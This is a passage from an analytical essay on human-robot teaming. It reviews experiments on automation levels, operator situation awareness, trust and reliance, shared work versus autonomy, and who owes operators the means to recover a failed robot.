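The researchers who combined the 18 experiments doubted that any middle level was best, because each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk when a person had to take over. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failed takeover would be serious. But the rank correlation they used was not well suited to finding a best level in the middle. It detects a steady rise or fall, so it could be near zero if awareness were highest halfway up the scale.

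Some arrangements also look intermediate but leave the operator passive, such as when the robot proposes a route and the operator technically makes the decision by clicking to approve it. Kaber and Endsley class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, since the person has to understand a plan they didn't make. An operator who has approved forty good routes may well approve the next without looking. Asking the operator to choose a destination before the robot suggests a route would demand more thought but take longer.

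The right level of autonomy may change within one mission. Kargarnovin and colleagues found that people accept high autonomy more readily in routine, predictable phases and prefer less of it when the work is uncertain or an action is irreversible. Their clearest evidence came from responses to cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, a robot could drive itself across an empty yard, but its operator would have to choose the path at the edge of a hole. Designers could use adaptive automation, which changes the level during a task, or have the operator and robot share the work throughout the mission.

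Communication delays and lost links limit all of these methods. Perseverance's operators can't step in to choose its path at the edge of a hole, because a command takes minutes to reach Mars. A scout robot that loses its link behind a wall has to either wait for its operator or carry on alone. If it carries on, the operator will miss whatever it does until the link returns, however involved they were before.

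## Trust, reliance and having no alternative

Before a scout robot drives behind a wall where it may lose its link, the operator has to decide how much to let it do on its own. Researchers have mostly studied this decision as a question of trust, and have looked for ways to keep operators from trusting the robot too much or too little. That helps an operator who has other ways to do the job, but much less if the robot is the only option.

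### How dependence, trust and reliance come apart

An operator depends on a robot when they lack the capacity to do a task without it. Trust is the operator's expectation about how well the robot will perform, and reliance is what the operator does, such as leaving a task to the robot or acting on its reports. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021) adopts Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust, which also requires the person to be uncertain and vulnerable, so that it matters whether the machine performs well.

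Each of the three can occur without the other two:

- A crew can't safely enter a building and has one robot, which has already broken down twice that morning. The operator expects it to break down again and leaves it in the truck. The crew depends on the robot, because it has no other way to see inside, but the operator neither trusts it nor relies on it.
- An operator can see a whole yard from a window and drives a robot across it with ease. She thinks the robot's own driving software is excellent, but steers by hand to stay in practice. She trusts the software without depending or relying on it.
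- A second operator could drive across the yard just as easily, and expects the software to get the robot stuck on the kerb. He uses it anyway while he makes a phone call, because freeing the robot would take only a minute. He relies on the software without trusting it or depending on it.

Researchers don't always distinguish between the terms. Schuler's (2024) dissertation on fallible warning systems, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, uses "dependence" for following a machine's advice, which is reliance. The difference between trust and reliance matters when reading experiments, because researchers can observe reliance but usually have to ask participants about trust, and participants' answers may not match their behavior.

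### Over-reliance and under-use

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is over-reliance, from disuse, which is neglecting or discarding automation that would have helped. An operator who drives a robot through rubble without looking at the video, because the robot's detector shows no hole, may be over-relying on the detector. An operator who switches the detector off after three false alarms may be under-using it.

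Whether an operator is wrong to trust or distrust a detector depends on how good the detector is compared with the operator. In a 2003 proposal that Schuler describes, Dzindolet and colleagues call it misuse to trust a machine that is less accurate than you are, and disuse to distrust one that is more accurate.

Lee and See's remedy is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. Alhaji and colleagues give an example from recycling, where a robot helps a worker unscrew the covers of old electric-car batteries. A worker who trusts the robot too little loosens every screw by hand. A worker who trusts it too much may let it try to remove a rusty or broken screw that it can't handle, and damaged battery cells can release hazardous substances.

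People make both errors. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports strong disuse. Participants judged whether a signal was present, sometimes with an automated aid that gave an answer and a level of certainty. The aid had a sensitivity (*d′*) of 3, so it would be right about 93% of the time if it was not biased towards either answer. Even so, participants using the aid did only slightly better than the least efficient models of combining two opinions predict, and they combined their judgements with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

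Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports an experiment in which US service members were sometimes sceptical of operating alongside AI-enhanced military technology. Their willingness to work with it depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. The scepticism contradicts an assumption in some US military plans that troops will trust such machines automatically. But the experiment measured attitudes, and a soldier ordered to use a robot may have to rely on it whatever they think of it.

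### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments to find out how accurate an aid has to be before it is worth having. According to Schuler's summary, an aid's benefits outweighed the harm from its errors only when it was right more than about 70% of the time.

Schuler's own analysis covers how people behaved in 22 studies. Participants did two tasks at once, one of them with an imperfect aid that either raised an alarm or stayed silent. They could follow the aid, ignore it or check it against the facts. The more accurate the aid, the more often they followed it without checking. The trend lines show people following alarms blindly more often than checking them once about 70% of alarms are true. For silences, the threshold is about 60% correct.

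The two 70% figures measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. Wickens and Dixon's is the reliability at which an aid starts to help, and Schuler's is the reliability at which people stop checking it. Schuler's lines for checking are also based on only three publications on alarms and two on silences.

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), people may keep following an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

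Others use an aid inconsistently. Schuler describes a habit called probability matching, in which people follow an alarm about as often as it is right. Suppose 70% of alarms are true and the operator can't check them. Acting on every alarm is right 70% of the time. Acting on a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. A false alarm from a robot's hole detector causes a needless detour, while a miss lets the robot fall in. Schuler cites a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people seemed to care more about misses. People followed alarms blindly about 25% less when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their blind reliance on silence dropped by the same amount when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%. However, Schuler's pooled data showed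 no significant difference between false alarms and misses.

The threshold is based on aids that detect or diagnose something, so it doesn't imply that a robot is worth sending if it completes 70% of its missions. It also compares working with the aid to working without it. An aid that is right 60% of the time is a nuisance to an operator who can see the ground and is right 75% of the time. If the operator can't see the ground and would otherwise have to guess, 60% may be the best accuracy available.

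### What people do after a robot fails

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reports the best-known experiment on robots that fail, which seems to show extreme over-reliance. A robot guided participants in an ordinary situation, and then the experimenters set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half had watched it guide badly only minutes earlier.

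The researchers observed reliance, and "overtrust" is one explanation of it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists others that the researchers considered. Participants may have realised that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Many were young students, who may trust technology more than other people do. Participants chose not to follow the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

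Later experiments have found that failure can reduce trust sharply. Alhaji and colleagues had 32 people work with a simulated industrial robot on five batteries, each with more rusty screws than the one before. In one run, the robot removed every screw. In another, it removed only the normal screws, and on the last battery it missed the screws and caused a simulated explosion. Average trust was about 6 out of 7 after the reliable run. After the unreliable run, it was 3.1 among people who had seen the reliable robot first and 2.3 among those who had not. Trust also fell faster than it built up.

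The unreliable robot was still perfectly reliable with normal screws, so a well-calibrated worker would have kept giving it those and held back the rusty ones. A single rating of overall trust can't show whether participants made that distinction.

Lost trust can also make people less helpful to the robot, which matters if the robot needs them to rescue it. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, had 54 people play two rounds of a computer game in which they and a robot moved boxes out of a house. For half the participants, the robot began to break and misplace boxes in the second round:

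| Group and round | Trust in the robot, out of 5 | Seconds to answer its calls for help |
|---|---|---|
| Robot works, first round | 4.15 | 12.1 |
| Robot works, second round | 4.02 | 7.5 |
| Robot will fail later, first round | 4.15 | 15.0 |
| Robot fails, second round | 1.44 | 30.4 |

People whose robot kept working answered its calls faster as they gained practice, while people whose robot failed took twice as long as before. The researchers class the effect on response time as small, and the times varied greatly between participants. Some of the delay may have been good strategy, since there was little point in helping a robot carry a box it was likely to break. If this also happens in the field, a robot that has failed once may wait longer for help the next time, and so may anyone depending on it.

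People can trust one teammate more than another even when both perform equally well. In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) had pairs of people search a virtual burning building, one as mission commander and the other as a safety officer who watched for dangerous gas. A navigator suggested directions when asked. In some trials the navigator was a researcher posing as another participant, and in others it was a robot controlled by a hidden researcher. Both drew on the same suggestions, so the robot was no less reliable than the human.

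Commanders nevertheless trusted the robot less. Safety officers, who had little to do with the navigator, showed no significant difference in trust. Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human navigator and 4.21 with the robot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With so few teams, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of half a victim.

The commanders asked the robot for directions about as often as they asked the human, but with the robot their teams paused for an average of 6.2 seconds to discuss what to do, compared with 1.0 second with the human. Spenceley and Mehta suggest that distrust may have caused the extra discussion. They ran many comparisons without correcting for the number, so the finding about pauses needs repeating. In a real fire, longer pauses would slow a team down, but they might also save it if the robot was about to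 lead it the wrong way.

### Knowing where the robot is weak

A robot's average accuracy can be a poor guide to when to rely on it. Suppose a scout robot's detector classifies dark patches on the ground as holes or safe ground. It is right 90% of the time in the open but only 60% of the time in rubble. The operator, judging from the video, is right 75% of the time in both. If the robot meets half its patches in each kind of terrain, the results are:

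| What the operator does | Open ground | Rubble | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the detector | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never relies on it | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Relies on it only in the open | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Relies on it only in rubble | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

Knowing only that the detector is right 75% of the time overall doesn't help an operator choose between the detector and their own eyes. Knowing on which terrain the detector is weak raises accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, while confusing its weak terrain with its strong terrain lowers accuracy by the same amount.

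The value of this knowledge depends on the route. If a share *p* of the patches is in the open, relying on the detector only there gives 75 + 15*p* per cent accuracy. Always relying on it gives 60 + 30*p* per cent, and never relying on it gives 75 per cent. The gain from selective reliance over the better of these other two rules is largest when half the patches are in the open, and disappears when the route is all open or all rubble.

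The operator also has to recognise the terrain. An operator who tells open ground from rubble correctly 80% of the time, and relies on the detector accordingly, would be right 79.5% of the time overall. The full 7.5 points is a best case, because a grainy picture that makes a patch hard to judge may also make it hard to tell whether the patch is in rubble.

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested whether people learn where a machine is weak. Their online study had 90 participants and used an AI adviser, not a robot, that was right 60% of the time. Participants made an initial decision about whether to land a probe on Mars, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They weren't told that the AI went wrong only in certain weather. Some participants saw only charts of the proposed landing,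 while others first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry.

When the AI was wrong, people with this context were significantly less likely to agree with it in the end. Their agreement fell towards 40%, so the context didn't protect them completely. It also made the task take more effort. People became more selective about when to agree with the AI, but across all the landings, neither their final agreement nor their reported trust in its abilities changed significantly.

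The context may have helped simply by giving participants better grounds for their own decisions, rather than insight into the AI. In a separate run with an AI that was always right, people who saw the context were more likely to choose the AI's answer before they knew what it was, which suggests that their own judgement had improved. The experiment was also a favourable test, because the context included the weather, the factor that predicted the AI's errors. The designers of a scout robot may not know in advance what will confuse its detector.

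Telling people about a machine's accuracy sometimes changes how they use it. Schuler cites a 2009 experiment with an aid for telling friendly from enemy targets. Targets it labelled "friend" were always friendly, but those it labelled "unknown" could be anyone. Participants who knew how far they could rely on these labels used the aid more appropriately. In a 2016 experiment, however, false statements about an aid's accuracy made no difference to how often people followed it over two to four days of use.

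An operator may not judge a robot's parts separately. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, distinguish component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid on its own record, from system-wide trust, in which they form one judgement of the whole. An operator with system-wide trust might stop using a good detector because the robot's gripper keeps jamming. In the terrain example, even component-specific trust is too coarse, because the operator should treat the same detector differently in different places.

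### When the operator has no choice

Calibrated trust improves results in the terrain example only because the operator can switch to their own judgement. Suppose instead that dust makes the video useless in rubble. Half the dark patches are holes, so a guess is right 50% of the time. The detector is right 60% of the time there, so it is now the best guide in rubble as well as in the open. An operator who knows exactly how weak it is will follow it everywhere and be right 75% of the time, the same as an operator who follows it blindly.

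Suppose the crew adds a drone whose camera brings the operator's own accuracy in rubble back up to 75%. An operator who doesn't know where the detector is weak may still always follow it or always ignore it, and will be right 75% of the time either way. Reaching 82.5% takes both the drone's view and the knowledge of when to use it, and in this example neither helps without the other.

In the second part of the battery experiment, the robot sometimes told participants that it could not remove a rusty screw. Some hesitated, but they had to command it to proceed because the researchers wanted to see how the warning affected trust. Even a warning that calibrated their trust well couldn't change what happened to the battery.

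The moving game shows the same limit. One person could carry a light box alone. Moving a medium box alone was possible but extremely slow, a soft dependence on the robot, while a heavy box always needed both partners, a hard dependence. After the robot began to fail, five times as many participants planned to start with the boxes they could carry alone. Distrust gave them a useful strategy for those boxes, but with a heavy box they could only work with the unreliable robot or leave the box behind.

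Under hard dependence, then, the operator needs a spare or a fallback, or has to decide not to start the task. Each of these changes the operator's options, which a more accurate attitude towards the robot can't do by itself.

A spare robot can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two robots each have a 61% chance of finishing a 12-hour mission without a failure, and their failures are unrelated, there is about an 85% chance that at least one will finish. The chance is lower if the same minefield or jammer could stop both.

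A fallback has to work without whatever has failed. For example, a second camera on the same radio link does not help when the link drops. A fallback that works may still be dangerous, as walking to the bomb was for Rivero's team leader.

Calibrated trust matters most before a mission starts, while someone can still decide against it. A commander who knows that a robot handles rubble poorly can keep it out, wait for better light or choose another route. Whoever makes that decision needs to know the robot's weaknesses, and that person may not be the operator. The options also narrow as the mission goes on. A crew can decide to wait for a second robot before it loads a wounded soldier onto the first, but not six hours into a twelve-hour journey.

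Not starting a trip can be as dangerous as making it. A wounded soldier may die if he stays where he is, and a robot with a 61% chance of finishing the trip may still be his best option. In that case the crew should send it, knowing that it may well fail, and prepare for that before it leaves.

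## Shared work or greater autonomy

A crew can prepare for a robot's failure before leaving, but its options depend partly on designers' earlier choices. Designers can have the person and robot work more closely together, so that the person already knows what the robot is doing when it needs help, or they can make the robot need help less often. Shared work takes up the operator's attention throughout the mission, while greater autonomy may leave the operator unprepared when the robot fails.

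### Giving the operator a reason to keep track

In 2013, Schuster and Jentsch made the case for shared work in three propositions. The first is that designers should measure operators' situation awareness and try to maximise it. The other two concern task interdependence, the degree to which team members must rely on each other to do their jobs well. Schuster and Jentsch propose that high autonomy leads to poor awareness when interdependence is low, but not when it is high. If they are right, the out-of-the-loop problem comes from combining an autonomous robot with separate work, not from autonomy alone.

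Schuster and Jentsch give the example of a soldier watching one building while a robot watches another. The soldier can do his job without hearing from the robot, so checking on it takes time away from that job. They expect him to check as little as possible, and to know less about the robot the more it can do alone.

Now suppose the soldier and the robot watch different rooms in the same building. A man who leaves the robot's room may walk into the soldier's, so the soldier needs the robot's reports for his own work. Time he spends on the robot therefore also advances the mission. The two still depend on each other only for information, not for physical work, so the soldier can stay out of the robot's room if it is dangerous.

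This argument has a gap, because sharing information keeps the soldier aware of what the robot has found but not necessarily of its condition. He needs to know where the man went, not whether the robot's battery is low or its left track is slipping. He will probably notice sooner if the reports stop, but he may not know why.

Schuster and Jentsch also acknowledge that research on human teams gives limited support for a direct link between task interdependence and performance. A meta-analysis they cite found that good teamwork mattered more to a team's effectiveness when members relied more on each other. On that evidence, interdependence makes good teamwork more important but doesn't ensure it.

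### Burden and opacity

A robot that can do little by itself burdens its operator, who has to keep telling it what to do. As the robot becomes more capable, the burden falls, but the robot may become opaque, meaning that its teammates can't keep track of its state and actions well enough to work with it. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) predicted that a team would therefore perform best with a less than fully autonomous robot, unless designers also helped the team's members to coordinate.

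They tested this with 24 students and a computer game. A student and a software agent fetched coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. The partners couldn't see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent never made a mistake, and it reported only that it had finished a task. Each student played once at each of four levels of autonomy:

1. The student ordered every action, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block.
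2. One order covered several actions, such as going to a room and entering it.
3. The student told the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent decided where to search.
4. The student told the agent to achieve the goal, and it did everything else, including deciding which block to fetch.

As autonomy increased, students found the agent less demanding, but they also felt less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were very unlikely to be due to chance, with test statistics of 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for awareness against a significance threshold of 7.8.

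The evidence on performance is weaker. Average completion times improved with autonomy up to a point and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of the students (20 of 24) did not have their fastest run at the highest level. If all four levels had been equally fast, about 18 students would have had their fastest run at one of the other three, so this figure adds very little.

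The errors better support the idea of opacity. Almost all the time that partners spent duplicating work by holding blocks of the same colour came at the highest level of autonomy. The agent also blocked the student's way into rooms most often at that level. Ten blocks were lost in total, five at the highest level and three at the lowest, where the students were busiest.

The agent could choose its own colour only at the highest level, though, so it could easily choose the same one as the student only at that level. A short message from the agent about which block it was fetching might have prevented many of these errors. Johnson and colleagues had deliberately left such messages out to see what would happen without them.

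An earlier pilot gives some idea of what the agent's partners were missing. In 2010, Johnson and colleagues had 12 people play the game in all-human teams of various sizes, talking freely. About 60% of what they said was progress updates and news about which blocks were where, none of which they needed to finish the game. As the order of the blocks became more complicated, progress updates came to dominate.

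Fifteen of the 24 students in the later experiment thought their team did best at the third level, and only four chose the fourth. The reasons students gave for preferring the third included being able to anticipate the agent and still having control.

The experiment therefore supports the trade-off between burden and opacity, at least as people experience it. It does not show that greater interdependence removes opacity, because the partners shared the same goal at every level. The agent also never failed, so nobody had to rescue it, and opacity is likely to harm an operator most during a rescue.

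### Making people and robots need each other more

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, varied interdependence. Each of their 72 participants worked with a virtual robot in two simulated rescues of up to ten minutes each. When interdependence was low, the person and the robot each had four victims to find and a separate place to take them. When it was high, they had to deliver eight victims to one place in a set order. The robot also lost the ability to carry critically injured adults and to tell injured boys from girls, and it asked the person to help with both.

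The researchers compared four versions of the robot, with 18 participants each:

- **Silent:** it sent messages only to ask for help.
- **Transparent:** it also reported what it was doing and what it had found.
- **Explainable:** it added reasons to these reports.
- **Adaptive:** it generally gave each reason only once, and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes.

The researchers paused each rescue twice and asked eight questions about the robot. The average shares of correct answers were:

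| Robot | Low interdependence | High interdependence | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% | 38 |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% | 17 |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% | 25 |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% | 24 |

Participants knew more about every version of the robot when interdependence was high. When it was low, those with the silent robot scored about as well as if they had guessed on a test where most questions had five possible answers. All three communicative robots improved awareness compared with the silent one when interdependence was low, but only the explainable robot did so by a statistically significant margin when interdependence was high.

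Three of the eight questions differed between the two conditions. One of the low-interdependence questions asked what the robot would do next. Two of the high-interdependence questions asked which victims the robot could not carry or identify. The answers to these two never changed, and the robot revealed them whenever it asked for help.

Three questions out of eight are worth 37.5 percentage points. If people got all three right when interdependence was high and all three wrong when it was low, that could explain the whole difference for three of the robots and nearly all of it for the silent one. This is an extreme case, and interdependence probably did improve awareness, but the differences in the table may be much larger than the real effect.

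High interdependence also raised average workload from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100 and lowered trust, reliance and team performance. Reliance fell partly because of the experiment's design. The researchers measured reliance by how many of the victims found by the person were rescued by the robot, and the robot could no longer carry some of them. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that performance fell because the work needed more coordination, but they note that other studies have found better performance with greater interdependence.

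People trusted the three communicative robots more than the silent one and felt they understood them better. Adding explanations to plain reports did not clearly increase trust or perceived understanding any further. The researchers found no significant effect of communication style on team performance or workload, so the extra messages did not seem to overload anyone.

Awareness was more strongly associated with performance when the partners depended on each other. Ten more points of awareness went with 2.7 more points of performance at high interdependence, but only 1 at low interdependence. This is only a correlation, but it fits Schuster and Jentsch's reasoning. It also makes the low awareness scores look less alarming, since people with separate work lost little by ignoring a robot that was doing its own job. They might have lost much more if the robot had got stuck, but the researchers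 did not make it fail.

### Sixteen search missions

The best argument for greater autonomy is that a robot that needs its operator can lose the communication link or the operator's attention. In 2010, Johnson and colleagues objected that "one cannot overcome failed autonomy with autonomy". That may be true once a robot is stuck, but better software can prevent it from getting stuck.

Operators also cause failures. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022), one operator recalled that during a run in a cave, he took over from software he and his colleagues didn't trust. The robots rolled over and were damaged.

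The researchers studied 16 missions based on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest, using robots and software from the CSIRO team that had competed in it. Four of the missions were hour-long cave runs the team had recorded earlier. In those four runs, the operators drove robots by hand for a total of less than nine minutes, which made the researchers wonder how much the operators were needed.

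The other 12 missions were a controlled comparison. In each, three or four ground robots had half an hour to search an outdoor course for 16 items, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. The two expert operators had each done about 100 runs. In six missions, the operator could direct the robots. In the other six, the robots chose where to go and the operator only confirmed what they had found, so "full autonomy" applied to exploring but not to recognising objects.

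| Measure | With an operator directing | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Items found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

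More than half of the operators' advantage in items found came from one of the six pairs of missions. Each pair matched a mission with an operator to an autonomous one on the same course. The autonomous total of 81 appears to include two items that the operator confirmed after time had run out. Without those two, the pairs of scores, with the operator's first, are 15 and 15, 16 and 13, 14 and 7, 14 and 14, 15 and 14, and 16 and 16.

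In the autonomous mission of that pair, the robots got stuck at a narrow gap and missed much of the course beyond it. The operator, who had to watch without helping, thought a short stretch of manual driving or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. One robot also got fencing caught in its tracks, and a safety observer stopped it for part of the mission. Even so, a little help at the gap might have recovered several of the missing items.

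The difference between two safety events and three is too small to support any conclusion. An observer also followed each robot and could stop it before it damaged itself or anything else, a safeguard that a crew at a real disaster couldn't count on.

Full autonomy did better on response time. In one operator-directed mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the detection for another ten minutes. In the matching autonomous mission, that delay was less than three minutes. If the mannequin had been a casualty, the time saved could have mattered more than finding a few extra ropes.

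Robinson and colleagues caution that the operators were not told to review quickly. The autonomous missions also came second in each pair, so the operators had already seen the items in the same places, which may have helped them confirm finds faster.

Operators drove the robots by hand for about two minutes per mission on average. Most of the time, they gave broader directions, such as which area to explore first. They still found these missions more demanding than the autonomous ones. After watching the robots work alone, operators trusted them more and said they would intervene less in future.

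But the operators could not always tell why the robots behaved as they did. One said he couldn't tell that a robot had a motor fault until he checked on it and saw that it hadn't moved. Ten years after the block-moving experiment, opacity was still a problem for experts working with real robots. The comparison covered only two operators and six pairs of missions, so it can't show how much an operator would help elsewhere or how novices would do.

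### Drones that can finish without a link

Autonomy can help small attack drones reach their targets when they lose contact with their pilots. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers developments up to late 2024, reports that portable jammers often protect valuable targets within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a drone may lose its link just when it most needs steering. With "last-mile navigation", the pilot confirms the target from further away, and the drone's computer guides the final approach.

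According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need an average of five to ten drones per successful strike without it and fewer than two with it. This roughly matches CSIS's separate estimate that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. Soldiers can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day, which also makes units less dependent on highly skilled pilots.

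CSIS based these figures on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers rather than on a controlled comparison, and the manufacturers have products to sell. Still, the reported improvement is large, and it is plausible because jamming would no longer leave the drone without guidance.

A ground robot would not necessarily benefit as much. The drone works alone for only a short time, after a person has chosen its target, and it usually destroys itself. Nobody has to take over from it or bring it home. A robot carrying a casualty may have to cross difficult ground for hours and has to arrive intact. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly explored autonomous navigation on the ground, and RAND's 2026 account suggests that this had not changed much.

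### Have Schuster and Jentsch's propositions been tested?

A direct test would need four conditions, with low and high autonomy each combined with separate and shared work. Schuster and Jentsch would expect greater autonomy to reduce awareness when the work is separate, but to reduce it much less, or not at all, when the work is shared. None of the three main experiments had this design:

| Experiment | Did it vary autonomy? | Did it vary interdependence? | How did it assess awareness? |
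|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, 2012 | Yes | No | Students ranked their own |
| Verhagen and colleagues, 2022 | Not separately | Yes | Questions about the robot |
| Robinson and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | No | Interviews only |

Verhagen and colleagues came closest, but their robot had fewer abilities when interdependence was high. Participants may have known more about the robot because they shared its goal, because it could do less alone, or because it kept asking for help.

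A more recent experiment has almost the arrangement that Schuster and Jentsch had in mind. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), a robot explores and finds places that need human attention, and a person goes to each one to complete a task. The robot doesn't wait, so their physical work is separate, but the person needs its discoveries to know where to go next. The researchers paused the task to ask participants about the robot and the surroundings, but they compared an augmented-reality display with a mobile one, not shared work with separate work.

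The propositions therefore seem to have gone without a direct test for 13 years, though parts of them have some support. People feel less aware of a more autonomous partner when it tells them little, and they probably learn more about a robot when their own task depends on it. None of these experiments showed that the second effect can cancel the first. Greater autonomy also does not always reduce awareness, since Lewis and Sycara's operators located victims more accurately when software planned the routes.

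### Which tasks favour which answer

Designers can sometimes provide for both shared work and greater autonomy. In 2010, Johnson and colleagues distinguished a robot's ability to do a task alone from its ability to give and accept help, and a robot can be good at both. The search robots could explore most of a course by themselves and still benefit from a waypoint at a narrow gap.

Making a robot less capable just to keep its operator attentive would be hard to justify. A robot that must wait for its operator's decisions is also useless when the link drops. The soldier and robot watching rooms in one building avoid this problem because each can carry on if they lose contact, though less effectively. Where possible, designers who want people and robots to share work should aim for this kind of soft dependence.

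Greater autonomy suits short tasks with a clear goal, especially if the communication link is likely to fail or events move too fast for the operator. The case for it is even stronger if nobody needs the robot back, as with an attack drone. Autonomy also suits routine exploration by several robots over easy ground, where the search robots sometimes did as well alone as with an expert.

Shared work is better when the person knows something the robot can't work out, the communications link is good enough to pass it on, and a mistake would be hard to undo. At the German chemical plant, for instance, the robot needed help from someone who could recognise the right reactor, and opening the wrong valve might have been disastrous.

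A long evacuation under jamming needs both shared work and greater autonomy. The robot has to cope when its link drops, and the operator has to know enough about the journey to take over when the link returns. Experiments offer little guidance on how to combine them over 12 hours, because most of the tasks lasted half an hour or less.

One possible compromise is for the robot to work alone until it needs help. For *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), researchers first let a four-legged Spot robot explore outdoors by itself to find out where its software struggled. Participants then supervised it on a map while checking pictures of objects it had detected. When an alert appeared, they decided whether to intervene by placing a waypoint. If they did, the robot went there and then resumed exploring.

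An alert from the robot could direct an operator's attention to places like the narrow gap in the search missions. But the robot has to recognise that it is in trouble, and the operator may have been looking at pictures of objects when the alert arrives. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), a review of existing standards, concludes that the quality of such handovers matters more as robots become more autonomous. It also finds that the standards lack requirements for the operator's mental state, so a robot could meet them and still hand control to someone who doesn't know where the robot is.

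## Why dependence creates obligations, and who bears them

A standard that lets a robot hand control to someone who doesn't know where it is has a hole in it. But the operator has grounds for complaint only if somebody owed them better. The argument that somebody did goes like this:

1. The operator is vulnerable to the robot's failure.
2. Other people expect the operator to recover from it.
3. Nobody can fairly hold a person to a task without giving them the means to do it.
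4. Situation awareness is one of those means.
5. Designers and commanders control whether the operator has it.
6. Designers and commanders therefore owe it to the operator to make it available.

### Vulnerable to harm and to blame

The philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have duties to many others besides those to whom they have made promises. As Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds explain his principle in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (2012), we must protect the interests of anyone who is especially vulnerable to our actions and choices. The more power someone has over another person's interests, the more they owe that person. Parents, for example, owe their children a great deal, whether or not they chose to be parents, because their children's welfare depends so heavily on what they do.

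In the ravine, Rivero's team was vulnerable in this sense to whoever decided where to put the Talon's cameras. An operator whose supply robot stalls on a safe road may depend on it just as much but loses only time. Goodin gives priority to people in dire need, so on his account what designers owe depends on how much harm a failure would do.

Operators far from any danger are still vulnerable to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people blame the nearest human for accidents that person had little power to prevent. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

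One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A jammed valve let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on false information from a control room that other people had designed.

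In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may have been looking at her phone and may well deserve some of the blame, but she did not write the software or turn off the emergency braking.

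Elish relies on a few famous accidents, which can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Months of inquiries had traced the overdoses to the manufacturer before the press reported them.

### What makes an expectation fair

Operators' jobs usually include recovering the robot, and US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. But the operator of a one-way attack drone is not expected to bring it back, so nobody owes that operator the means to do so.

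A commander may still reasonably ask an operator to try to free a robot that has only one working camera, but it would be unfair to blame the operator if the attempt failed because the robot lacked a second. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), distinguishes duties, which require particular actions, from responsibilities, which require results and which people can meet more or less completely. So an operator with poor equipment can be responsible for doing as much as it allows, while someone else is responsible for the rest.

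Fairness alone doesn't establish the duty to provide awareness, however. A manufacturer or an army could treat operators fairly by promising never to blame them, without changing the display. The robot would still be stuck, perhaps with a casualty on board. Because that harm happens whoever takes the blame, the duty must also rest on Goodin's principle.

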